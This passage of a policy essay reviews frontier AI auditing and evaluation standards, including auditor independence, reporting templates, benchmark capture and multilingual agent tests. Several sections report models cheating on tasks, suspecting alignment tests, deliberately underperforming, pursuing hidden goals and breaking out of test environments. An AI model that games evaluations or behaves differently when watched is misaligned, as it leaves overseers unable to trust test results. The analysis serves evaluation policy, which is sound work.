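Auditors also find it harder to stay independent with so few clients. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. A firm needs at least seven clients of equal size to stay within the 15% limit, or ten to stay within 10%. There may not be enough frontier developers to support several specialist firms within those limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds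 of work.

Another answer is for insurers, regulators or an industry levy to fund audits, instead of the company being audited. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. Pooling would stop a company from directly rewarding a lenient auditor, but auditors would still not be independent of the industry unless someone outside it decided who received the money.

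AI auditors also have a problem that accountants don't, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Even on its own terms, financial auditing is not a clear success. PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found auditors following procedures mechanically, in ways that could miss larger problems. Audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, as the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard showed. Much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only "reasonable assurance". An "AAL-1" label on a chatbot could easily cause the same misunderstanding.

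*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, and reports that their testing windows rarely exceed a few weeks. Demand for auditors will grow, partly because Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain from that demand, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Their work also gives them relevant expertise, but they should not be the only people who decide what auditors must do.

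### What evaluation reports leave out

Rules on reporting are less ambitious and could start sooner. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for the context a reader needs to interpret an evaluation, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. The template has six fields, and in each the evaluator should also state assumptions, limitations and the reasons for important choices.

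The researchers scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025. They gave each field 0 if the report omitted it, 1 if coverage was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive.

| Field | What the evaluator should disclose | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise, track record and background | 0.75 |
| Evaluation scope | What was under test and why, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
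| Methodology | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Which version of the model, with how much time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Process integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |

The reports were reasonably informative about the test but very poor on the relationship between the evaluator and the company. Only three of the 20 disclosed anything about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and none of the three gave full details. Seven gave some information about access. Practice also varied within companies. For example, the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

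These reports are now old, and companies may have improved. A more recent survey covers far more results but asks different questions. *Evaluation Cards*, released in June 2026, combines information about benchmarks, test runs and models from existing databases into a single record. Its reporting framework follows an evaluation through five stages:

1. Design, including the construct and evidence of validity.
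2. Preparation, including the protocol, scoring rules and checks for leaked questions.
3. Execution, including logs and any changes made during the run.
4. Lifecycle, including access to the data and later maintenance of the test.
5. Reporting and publication.

The live tool covers only the parts of this framework likely to appear in published material. It traces each score to the specific test it came from. For example, a headline score of 0.994 on "MATH", a family of mathematics benchmarks, is accuracy on the advanced questions in one version, MATH-500. The tool also flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported the score and whether other scores are comparable.

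The researchers applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the token limit. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields.

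For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures may overstate how much developers left undisclosed, because a developer could have disclosed a setting in a long PDF that the databases didn't include. Even then, a regulator comparing hundreds of models would have trouble finding that setting.

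### Standards for sensitive tests and independent evaluators

General templates leave out details that matter for particular risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society when they wrote STREAM, the 2025 framework for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. In a report that follows STREAM, the developer explains what the test measures, how it ran the test and how the result affected its decisions. The last item is especially useful to a regulator, who can learn little from a score without knowing what the company would have done if it had been higher. STREAM includes a three-page template, so length is not a good reason to omit these details.

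AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the relationship between evaluator and company. The forum launched in December 2025 with eight founding members, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Payment should not depend on the result, and evaluators should be free to choose their own metrics and success criteria. A report should identify the evaluator, the scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication. These are largely the topics on which the 20 earlier reports did worst.

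Adoption is voluntary, and an evaluator that insists on the full terms risks losing access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that independent watchdogs regularly publish assessments of which evaluations meet AEF-1. These assessments would put some pressure on companies, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may still quietly accept less than the full terms.

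In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state the intent of an evaluation and the context of use it represents. A test that imitates an ordinary customer supports different conclusions from one that imitates a skilled criminal. But according to UK AISI's summary, the institute would withhold sensitive details such as weapons-related datasets and working jailbreaks. Publishing these could help attackers or spoil later tests.

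This is a sensible compromise for the public version of a report. A regulator or accredited auditor should see the full report, because an evaluator could otherwise cite security to hide a weak test. UK AISI treats how flexible reporting templates should be as an open question. A template that is too rigid would fit some evaluations badly, but too much flexibility would let evaluators skip awkward fields.

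### Company guidance, and why access is not enough

Leading AI companies also support outside evaluation, but on terms that leave them more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member firms use third-party assessments to confirm their own findings, add an independent method and bring in expertise they lack. It recommends these assessments "where appropriate". The firms normally decide what is appropriate, so a company could follow the guidance without commissioning an outside assessment of its most worrying model.

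OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more specific, recommending that evaluators start with the claim they want to support and choose a set-up that suits it. Like the International Network's guidance, it distinguishes finding the most a model can do from comparing models. It also recommends that tests of safeguards match the attackers' resources, a principle the EU code applies to elicitation.

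The playbook reports that when UK AISI raised the token limit on a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe such a score as performance within a given budget, not as the most the model can do.

It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. An attack that rarely succeeds can still be cheap enough to repeat until it works. Suppose a model succeeds in only 2% of attempts at a cyberattack, and each attempt costs $50. An attacker would need 50 attempts on average, or $2,500, for one success, which is a small expense for a criminal hoping to extort a million dollars from a hospital.

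Evaluators should report how they checked for faults that distort scores, including cheating by the model, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. This list from OpenAI is good, and a company that faces these tests is well placed to know what goes wrong in them. But it does not cover who selects and pays the evaluator, or whether the company can block publication. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable because many users will have the same tool, but evaluators should be free to use something better.

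Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that key AI companies have committed to giving evaluators access to their operations. Its title is a fair criticism of any standard that counts outside tests or weeks of access, because an evaluator can have full access and still run a poor test or misread a good one.

In one case from OpenAI's playbook, the evaluator METR needed both access and human review to produce a reliable estimate. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

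In the other case, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead developers to block its release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo also read its reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of the samples that it suspected an alignment test. Apollo would have missed this if it had seen only the answers. The model's good behaviour may therefore be weaker evidence of what it would do when it did not suspect a test.

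### A well-documented test of the wrong thing

The main objection is that an evaluation can satisfy every rule about auditors and reports and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose an accredited auditor with no ties to Brannock gives its model a 500-question multiple-choice quiz on network security. The auditor registers the method in advance, has full access, completes every field of an audit card and publishes the results. Even if a second auditor gets the same score, the quiz doesn't show whether the model can break into a hospital's network.

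Audit cards would not detect the problem, and their designers did not intend them to. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly evaluators reported their work. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Their survey therefore cannot show whether better-documented evaluations are also better tests.

Supporters can reply that disclosure at least makes the mistake visible. If the report describes the quiz and then concludes that the model cannot attack a hospital, an expert will see that the quiz doesn't support the conclusion. A score alone wouldn't show this, but the advantage depends on an expert reading the report and having the power to reject it. The AI Office may have both the expertise and the power, but a hospital manager choosing software probably has neither and will look for the auditor's seal.

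They can also reply that a competent auditor would never choose the quiz, which is probably true of an example this crude. But good auditors may disagree about harder cases that depend on judgement, such as whether 40 simulated networks without security staff are realistic enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If their conclusions often differ, a regulator learns little from accreditation about whether to believe any one auditor.

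A stricter reporting rule could help. OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to explain why their set-up is a credible proxy for the ability they claim to measure, and an evaluator using the quiz would struggle to do that. Reporting rules can also improve the tests themselves, since an evaluator who must report how many successes involved cheating has to look for cheating. But someone still has to decide which explanations are good enough. If the AI Office ruled that a multiple-choice quiz could never support a claim about real attacks, it would be setting a standard for tests and would have to keep it up to date.

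## The case against making evaluation standards binding now

Sceptics doubt that regulators could write many rules as safe as refusing to accept a multiple-choice quiz as evidence about real attacks, to which few evaluators would object. Some think the methods are too weak to put into law. Others think that evaluations depend on assumptions nobody can yet defend, or that whoever designs the tests ends up making political decisions for everyone else. Some of these arguments undermine each other.

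### Putting weak methods into law

Even NIST, which exists partly to promote standards, warns against writing them too early. According to the agency's strategy, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

The plan sorts topics by how ready they are for standards. NIST thought there was a good basis for standards on general matters, such as how to demonstrate construct validity, and on tests for bias. It thought red-teaming protocols, tests of effects on people in realistic settings, and measures of how well safeguards work might need more research first. These make up much of what a regulator of dangerous models needs. The science has advanced since 2024, and NIST now has a draft on uplift, but that draft is still far from a settled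 method.

A weak method is hard to remove once it is in law, because companies train staff and build software around it. El Filali and Bedar call prescriptive rules on evaluation fragile and quickly obsolete, since the right test depends closely on how a system works. A law based on today's tests would also have the same gaps as those tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

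The greater danger is false assurance, which Paskov and colleagues also feared. Suppose one in ten new models could help a novice attack a hospital, and the law requires a test that catches 60% of those models and never raises a false alarm. After a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 4%, which is useful to know. But a hospital manager who believes the test catches 95% will think the chance is about half a percent, and may cancel the extra security staff. Voluntary tests can mislead people too, but this mistake is more likely when the law requires the test.

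The sceptics' best evidence comes from a developer. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy set capability levels in advance that would each trigger stricter safeguards. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) admits that these levels were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the study ended. If a developer with full access to its own model can't tell whether the model has reached a capability level, an outside regulator will struggle too.

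But Anthropic treated the doubtful cases as though the models had crossed the threshold, and switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. A law could do the same by stating what a provider must do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic also reports that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for getting other companies to act. This is a good reason to want a binding rule, because voluntary coordination seems to fail exactly when the science is unsettled.

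Manheim, who led the proposal for audit standards boards, replies more bluntly in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. Manheim accepts most of the technical complaints but argues that even a bad evaluation gives some information if its readers understand what it measured, whereas the usual alternative is to make policy with no evidence.

Other industries began safety testing before the science behind it was finished. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, where safety testing depended on repeatedly refining the measures and building institutions to do it. If regulators wait until evaluation methods are good, they may lose much of the practical experience that would improve those methods. This supports starting early with rules that are easy to change, but not writing a particular benchmark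 into a statute.

### *Declare and Justify*

Better methods would answer much of the complaint about immaturity, but they may not solve a problem raised in *Declare and Justify*. In that paper, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask what must be true before a low score can count as evidence of safety.

A developer lists the ways its model could cause harm, designs "proxy tasks" that stand in for those harms, and tries to get the model to complete them. If the model fails, the developer concludes it is probably safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind that conclusion, and Brannock's hacking test on 40 simulated networks depends on all three.

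**Threat modelling.** Evaluators have to think of every relevant way to cause harm. Brannock worried about a criminal who starts with one stolen password and works through a network. Testing on the 40 networks would not show whether its model could instead plant malicious code in software that the hospital buys. Barnett and Thiergart think experts might be able to find every route that human attackers would find, although this is harder if the attackers work for a state. An AI acting on its own might notice routes that no human would.

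Failing a proxy test shows that a model can't carry out a real attack only if the attack requires the skill being tested. A correlation between the skill and success isn't enough. A model that can't navigate a simulated network might still take over a real one by persuading the help desk to reset an administrator's password. For misuse, evaluators who know enough about real attackers could perhaps justify assuming that the skill is necessary. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify that assumption for an autonomous AI, which might succeed by methods humans wouldn't use.

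Evaluators must elicit enough of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives an example of failure to do this. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

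To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. They can do this if they have a version without safeguards and the public has only monitored access, but they would lose this advantage if someone stole the model's weights. To assess the risk from an autonomous AI, evaluators must get close to the true limit of what the model can do, and the model may be underperforming on purpose. Fine-tuning can counter this when people have examples to train on, but nobody has examples of a type of attack that humans haven't discovered.

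Developers also use evaluations to predict whether their next model will be dangerous, which requires seven more assumptions. They look for "precursor" abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones and leave time to react.

| Assumption about future models | How it could fail | Can developers justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every threat the next model could pose | The model makes a new kind of attack possible | Perhaps one day for misuse; not for autonomous AI |
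| The proxy tasks measure the precursors | A model has the precursor ability but fails the task | As hard as for existing models |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors | A model reaches it by another route | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers bring out the precursors in full | Weak prompts, or deliberate underperformance | As hard as for existing models |
| There is a large enough gap in computing power between precursor and danger | Both appear together, or between two rounds of testing | Not robustly |
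| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Better data or algorithms raise ability unnoticed | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts from the results are accurate | A new algorithm breaks the trend | Not yet, because nobody has a track record |

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, unless publication would help attackers. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if an evaluation revealed unacceptable danger, if the developer didn't list its assumptions, or if the reviewers found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Developers should probably still run evaluations whose assumptions don't meet this standard, but they couldn't use the results to argue that a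 model is safe.

The proposal doesn't put a number on "very high". If each of the three assumptions about an existing model has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is 86%. For all ten assumptions, it is 60%. A reviewer who approved each assumption separately could therefore approve a case with a 40% chance that at least one assumption is false.

Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions about autonomous AI, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly to the leading developers would have to stop them at once. Someone who favours a moratorium may think that is the correct result, but a legislature that thought it was voting for better testing would not have expected it. The proposal is also itself a binding standard, although it governs the argument for safety and leaves the method of testing open.

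The "declare" half is easier to adopt, and parts of it already exist. The EU code requires providers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for release would fail. Under the International Network's principles, as UK AISI reports them, evaluators should lay out justifications and uncertainties whenever they use results to support claims about the real world. Companies don't yet do this well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 50% on stating its key assumptions, because the framework acknowledged that its safety arguments needed many assumptions but didn't spell them out.

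The "justify" half is also feasible, at least as a way of finding gaps. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined an argument that a model could not pursue hidden goals. They found weak assumptions about human oversight and no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed. Evaluators sometimes raise similar criticisms of their own results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Apollo Research found Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not be reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

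The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that their criticism applies less to high scores. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can do so, however poor the elicitation and however many other threats the evaluators overlooked. Two of the three assumptions therefore no longer matter, though someone still has to argue that success in the simulation would carry over to a real hospital. A law could use evaluations to add duties without letting a low score remove any. Barnett and Thiergart come close to this position when they write that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which someone must act. Appendix 2 of the EU code instead reduces scrutiny for models with low benchmark scores, which makes it much more vulnerable to their criticism.

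### When a test stands in for a standard

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) focus more on who gets to write the tests than on whether the tests work. They argue that companies and governments talk about evaluations as though they were standards. Under the NIST definition they use, a standard is a technical process that experts have agreed on and a recognised body has usually approved. A benchmark may be just as technical, but often one company or research group wrote it without anyone else's agreement.

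In most fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. A crash test, for instance, checks a child's car seat against limits a regulator has already set. In AI, the test often comes first and replaces the agreement. Abdu and Jacobs call this confusion the "standards metaphor", and they think it gives evaluations unearned authority.

The confusion matters because tests contain political choices. The hypothetical hiring tool described earlier was much worse at identifying qualified women than qualified men. Whoever writes a fairness test for it must decide how large a gap to tolerate, and may never tell anyone they made that choice. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a safety leaderboard where users could tick boxes for "Ethics", "Fairness" and "Privacy". OpenAI has described itself as leading on safety, citing its work on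 child protection, bias and elections. Abdu and Jacobs object that writing a test on a subject doesn't make a company an expert in it. Specialists in consumer protection or civil rights lose influence as AI researchers gain it.

Abdu and Jacobs also give examples from outside companies. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, openly describes them as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". The US and UK bodies responsible for AI standards have both listed evaluations among their main tasks. The problem also arises outside AI. Abdu and Jacobs cite research on how the US Food and Drug Administration went beyond asking whether a product is safe and effective and began to consider whether its decisions would help or hinder innovation.

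Abdu and Jacobs's example of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less convincing. He told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that for aircraft and cars, and they read this as a case for delaying regulation and funding technical research. But the passage they quote asks for money to make a testing and auditing regime work, which is compatible with regulating soon. Their evidence also consists largely of how companies and agencies describe themselves, and they don't trace a specific regulatory decision to the confusion. Still, their point about Amodei exposes a tension among the sceptics, because making the law wait for better science leaves the subject to the people doing that science, many of whom work for the companies being tested.

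*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly by citing the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the problems, and the two organisations had agreed to keep that secret until the model's release. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The paper also quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

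Money can have the same effect without any secret agreement. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for what happens when an evaluator depends on revenue from the companies it tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that couldn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another, so the ratings stopped reflecting the risk.

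These cases are good evidence of capture, but less clearly evidence against binding standards, since OpenAI and Meta used those benchmarks voluntarily. A legal duty to disclose who paid for a test, and to report the result for every version tested, would have made both episodes harder to hide. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about medicine, where women gained a proper place in American drug trials through new venues, funding and mandates, including a 1993 FDA guideline, rather than through goodwill.

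Abdu and Jacobs want meaningful standards to come before evaluations, with experts on each kind of harm and members of the public taking part. They warn that giving existing evaluations the form of standards would make the choices hidden in them harder to challenge. This would happen if a committee approved a company's benchmark without reconsidering what it measures.

### What could take the place of evaluation standards

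**Liability and regulation by outcome.** The law could make companies pay for the harm their models cause instead of regulating how they test them, so no committee would have to choose a benchmark. A company usually knows more about its product than a regulator does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

This works badly for very large harms. Suppose Brannock's model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that costs €20 billion. The expected damage is €200 million a year. But if Brannock has assets of €1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is €10 million a year. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, unless the law also makes it carry enough insurance. A court would also have to decide whether the model caused the attack and whether Brannock had taken reasonable care, and it would probably look for an accepted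 standard of testing. Kalkar and colleagues note that under a pilot scheme in Connecticut, companies that pass independent verification can use it as supporting evidence in civil cases.

Regulators could instead set a result that companies must achieve, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, and let them decide how to achieve it, but someone would still have to measure that rate. Abdu and Jacobs cite the legal scholar Cary Coglianese's work on how this kind of regulation falls short when nobody has properly defined good performance.

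Mandatory disclosure can require companies to publish their methods, results and safety plans before anyone agrees on the best test. Anthropic favours this approach, and its policy now includes risk reports every three to six months and safety goals that are public but not binding. Disclosure takes few resources and works even when methods change. But a company can truthfully disclose a poor test and still release the model.

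Incident reports describe real failures, so they don't depend on simulations and can reveal threats that no evaluator had imagined. The AI Office could investigate the 2026 break-outs from test environments without any agreed benchmark. Reports could also show which tests had predicted trouble, which the field badly needs to know. But they arrive after the event, so they suit frequent, limited harms much better than rare catastrophes.

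*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand their private evaluations to independent organisations, which would run them on many companies' models and publish the results without revealing the questions. Until such organisations exist, the companies would agree on how to run public benchmarks and sign a joint report. This stopgap is quicker, but the companies being tested would set the method, which Abdu and Jacobs warn about.

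All of these are worth having. None of them tells an official whether Brannock tested its model properly before releasing it.

### Governments are already using the results

Article 55 already requires evaluations, and the AI Office may act on what it finds, so waiting until evaluations improve before using them is not an option, as sceptics sometimes imply it is. Without a shared standard, each provider in effect sets its own, and the provider has a stake in the result.

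*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site as its authors' own opinion, describes the testing governments now do. Eleven jurisdictions have followed the UK and the US in setting up model-testing institutes or similar bodies. NIST's centre has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data.

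The roadmap accepts that current evaluations often fail to predict real performance, but treats this as a reason to invest in them. Its steps are:

1. Balance common methods with adjustments for language, culture and use.
2. Test throughout a system's life, including after release.
3. Train qualified examiners and find ways to explain results to ordinary users.
4. Fit the evaluation to the organisation's role, since a hospital that uses a model needs different tests from the company that built it.
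5. Develop evaluations through an efficient process that draws on industry, governments, academics and civil society around the world.

Its most useful argument is that if countries used similar evaluations, companies could operate across borders more cheaply, even where one country made the tests compulsory and another didn't. This doesn't settle whether the tests should be compulsory, which is the question the sceptics care about. The steps are also very general. Few people would oppose a balance between common and local methods, but the hard part is deciding which questions should stay the same across countries.

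### Objections to rigid standards and objections to any standard

Some of the sceptics' objections disappear if the standard is flexible. Others would apply to almost any standard, including a voluntary one.

| Objection | What it counts against | What a flexible standard could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods go out of date | Rigid standards | Require a quality, such as strong elicitation, and revise the details often |
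| Some risks have no reliable test | Rigid standards that demand a score anyway | Let evaluators report that they cannot tell |
| People trust a pass too much | Any standard, especially one with a seal | Limit what a pass may claim, though many people won't read the limits |
| A low score does not prove that an ability is absent | Any standard that lets low scores justify release | Very little, beyond requiring other safeguards as well |
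| Tests contain political choices | Any standard, and equally having none | Make the choices openly, with the public represented |

The objection about low scores is the most serious, because revising the standard more often would not remove it. The objection is strongest for autonomous AI and weaker for misuse, where evaluators can at least compare themselves with human attackers. A regulator could reasonably accept a good hacking test as part of the case for releasing a model to vetted customers, but refuse to accept any behavioural test as proof that a model would never act against its developer.

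Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a standards body separate the criteria that evaluators can already check reliably from those that still lack a sound method. Only the first group would be compulsory at the start, and further requirements would follow as methods improved. Evaluators would have to say when no reliable method existed. They could also return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. If Brannock refused to hand over its logs, the evaluator would report that it could not judge the model. A binding rule could then stop Brannock from citing the test as grounds for release.

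## Do evaluators agree on good practice, and do their results repeat?

Kalkar and colleagues would require only the criteria that evaluators can already check reliably. To find those criteria, a standards body needs to know where experts agree on method and whether separate teams running the same test get the same result. Experts agree on much of the method, at least in general terms. There is less evidence on whether results repeat, but it suggests that a score can change by ten points or more for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

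### Where experts agree

A Delphi study is a structured survey used to look for agreement among experts. Participants rate a list of statements, see how the whole group answered, then rate the statements again. They usually answer anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor or a large employer.

*Evaluation Cards* reviews the literature on evaluation practice, partly to prepare for a study of this kind. Two reviewers worked on each step and outside experts commented, but the paper warns that its review relies on highly cited work and may underrepresent newer or marginal views. The Evals-Consensus project has since published guidance based on a Delphi process and a public consultation. According to the "AI Evaluation" Digest (2026), the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and people and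 organisations around the world have signed an accompanying statement. The project's head of methodology is David Manheim, who led the proposal for audit standards boards, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*.

Consensus in a Delphi study depends on a threshold the organisers choose, often around 75% agreement, and a practice can reach it even when one group rejects it. Suppose a study has 120 participants, including 15 regulators who would have to enforce the practice. If 12 of the regulators oppose it and everyone else supports it, agreement is still 90%. Anyone turning such results into a standard should therefore look at laboratories, auditors and regulators separately. Laboratories and regulators have reasons to disagree, because laboratories bear much of the cost of testing, while regulators need results they can compare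 across companies.

A survey of this kind also favours statements that are hard to oppose. Nearly every expert will accept "report your uncertainty", but far fewer would accept "use at least 600 tasks", which is closer to what an auditor needs.

The International Network's areas of consensus, published in February 2026, have the same limitation. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. Some would be easy to audit:

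- Evaluators should state what an evaluation is for before they design or run it.
- They should describe each evaluation separately in the report, including how they elicited the model's abilities.
- They should carry out quality checks, such as reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- They should make the headline findings clear to readers who aren't specialists.

The other four are harder to check. Evaluations should be transparent and "in principle" repeatable. Test settings should suit the purpose, whether that is to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use. Results should be robust and generalise, which requires uncertainty estimates and realistic software around the model. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures. An auditor can easily see whether a report contains an uncertainty estimate, but the network does not specify how to calculate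 one.

The network also published five questions that its members and the companies they consulted had not settled. Four were which measures evaluators should prioritise, how much they should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models. The fifth was whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. Some third-party evaluators use one, but others at the meeting noted that many evaluations, such as runs of public benchmarks, don't measure risk at all. This question is probably the most important of the five for a regulator, because a score without a risk model gives no reason to restrict anything.

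Individual members have since proposed answers to some of these questions. UK AISI reports that Singapore's institute recommends testing systems by identifying the relevant risks, building realistic environments, and choosing metrics that cover both the result and how an agent reached it. It also recommends combining fixed rules, AI graders and human graders. The network has not adopted these recommendations as consensus.

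Governments also have their own interests in what counts as agreed practice. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said its centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that researchers have several ways to produce evidence for policymakers and a few new ways to synthesise it, but no way to form a consensus about it. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, fill this gap, both because of its strengths and because the alternatives are poor. A conference could draw on far more researchers than ten government bodies can, and it would not act for any one country. But many attendees work for the companies that regulators want to test, so it would need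 conflict-of-interest rules much like the taskforce's. It would also have to get researchers to agree on specific methods, on which the network has made less progress.

### What the joint tests found

The network's members have also run tests together. Two reports published in January 2026 describe exercises led mainly by Singapore's institute, with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether chat models' safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether agents with tools would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The UK led a separate part on cybersecurity. The main aim of both exercises was to learn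 about the methods, not to rank the models.

| | Chat exercise | Agent exercise (fraud and leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Models under test | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with results anonymised | A larger closed model (A) and a smaller open one (B) |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Test items per language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average share of safe results, by human judgement | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
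| Disagreement between AI and human graders | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–36% for one AI grader, 23–41% for the other |

The last row matters most for a standard. Evaluators use AI graders because people can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, but a grader's errors can change the result more than sampling error does. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error from sampling is about eight points either way. An AI grader that recognised every safe run but also passed a fifth of the unsafe ones would produce a pass rate of 57%, 11 points too high, while disagreeing with the human graders on only 11% of tasks. In the agent exercise, both AI graders disagreed with the humans more often than that in every language.

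The graders' mistakes in these exercises mostly went one way, so they cancelled out less than they would have if the graders had been too strict as often as too lenient. In the agent exercise, AI graders were more lenient than people in most languages, though both were stricter in Mandarin. In the chat exercise, the most common reason for disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. For example, one user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair, and the model listed practical requirements and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human rejected it because the level of detail seemed to encourage the test.

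Human annotators are also an imperfect reference. In the agent exercise, they disagreed about whether sending a patient's details to a doctor without anonymising them was harmful. Some gave a verdict even on unclear cases, while others marked them "not applicable". The report's pass rate is the number of passes divided by all tasks, so an annotator who uses "not applicable" more often produces a lower pass rate from the same transcripts.

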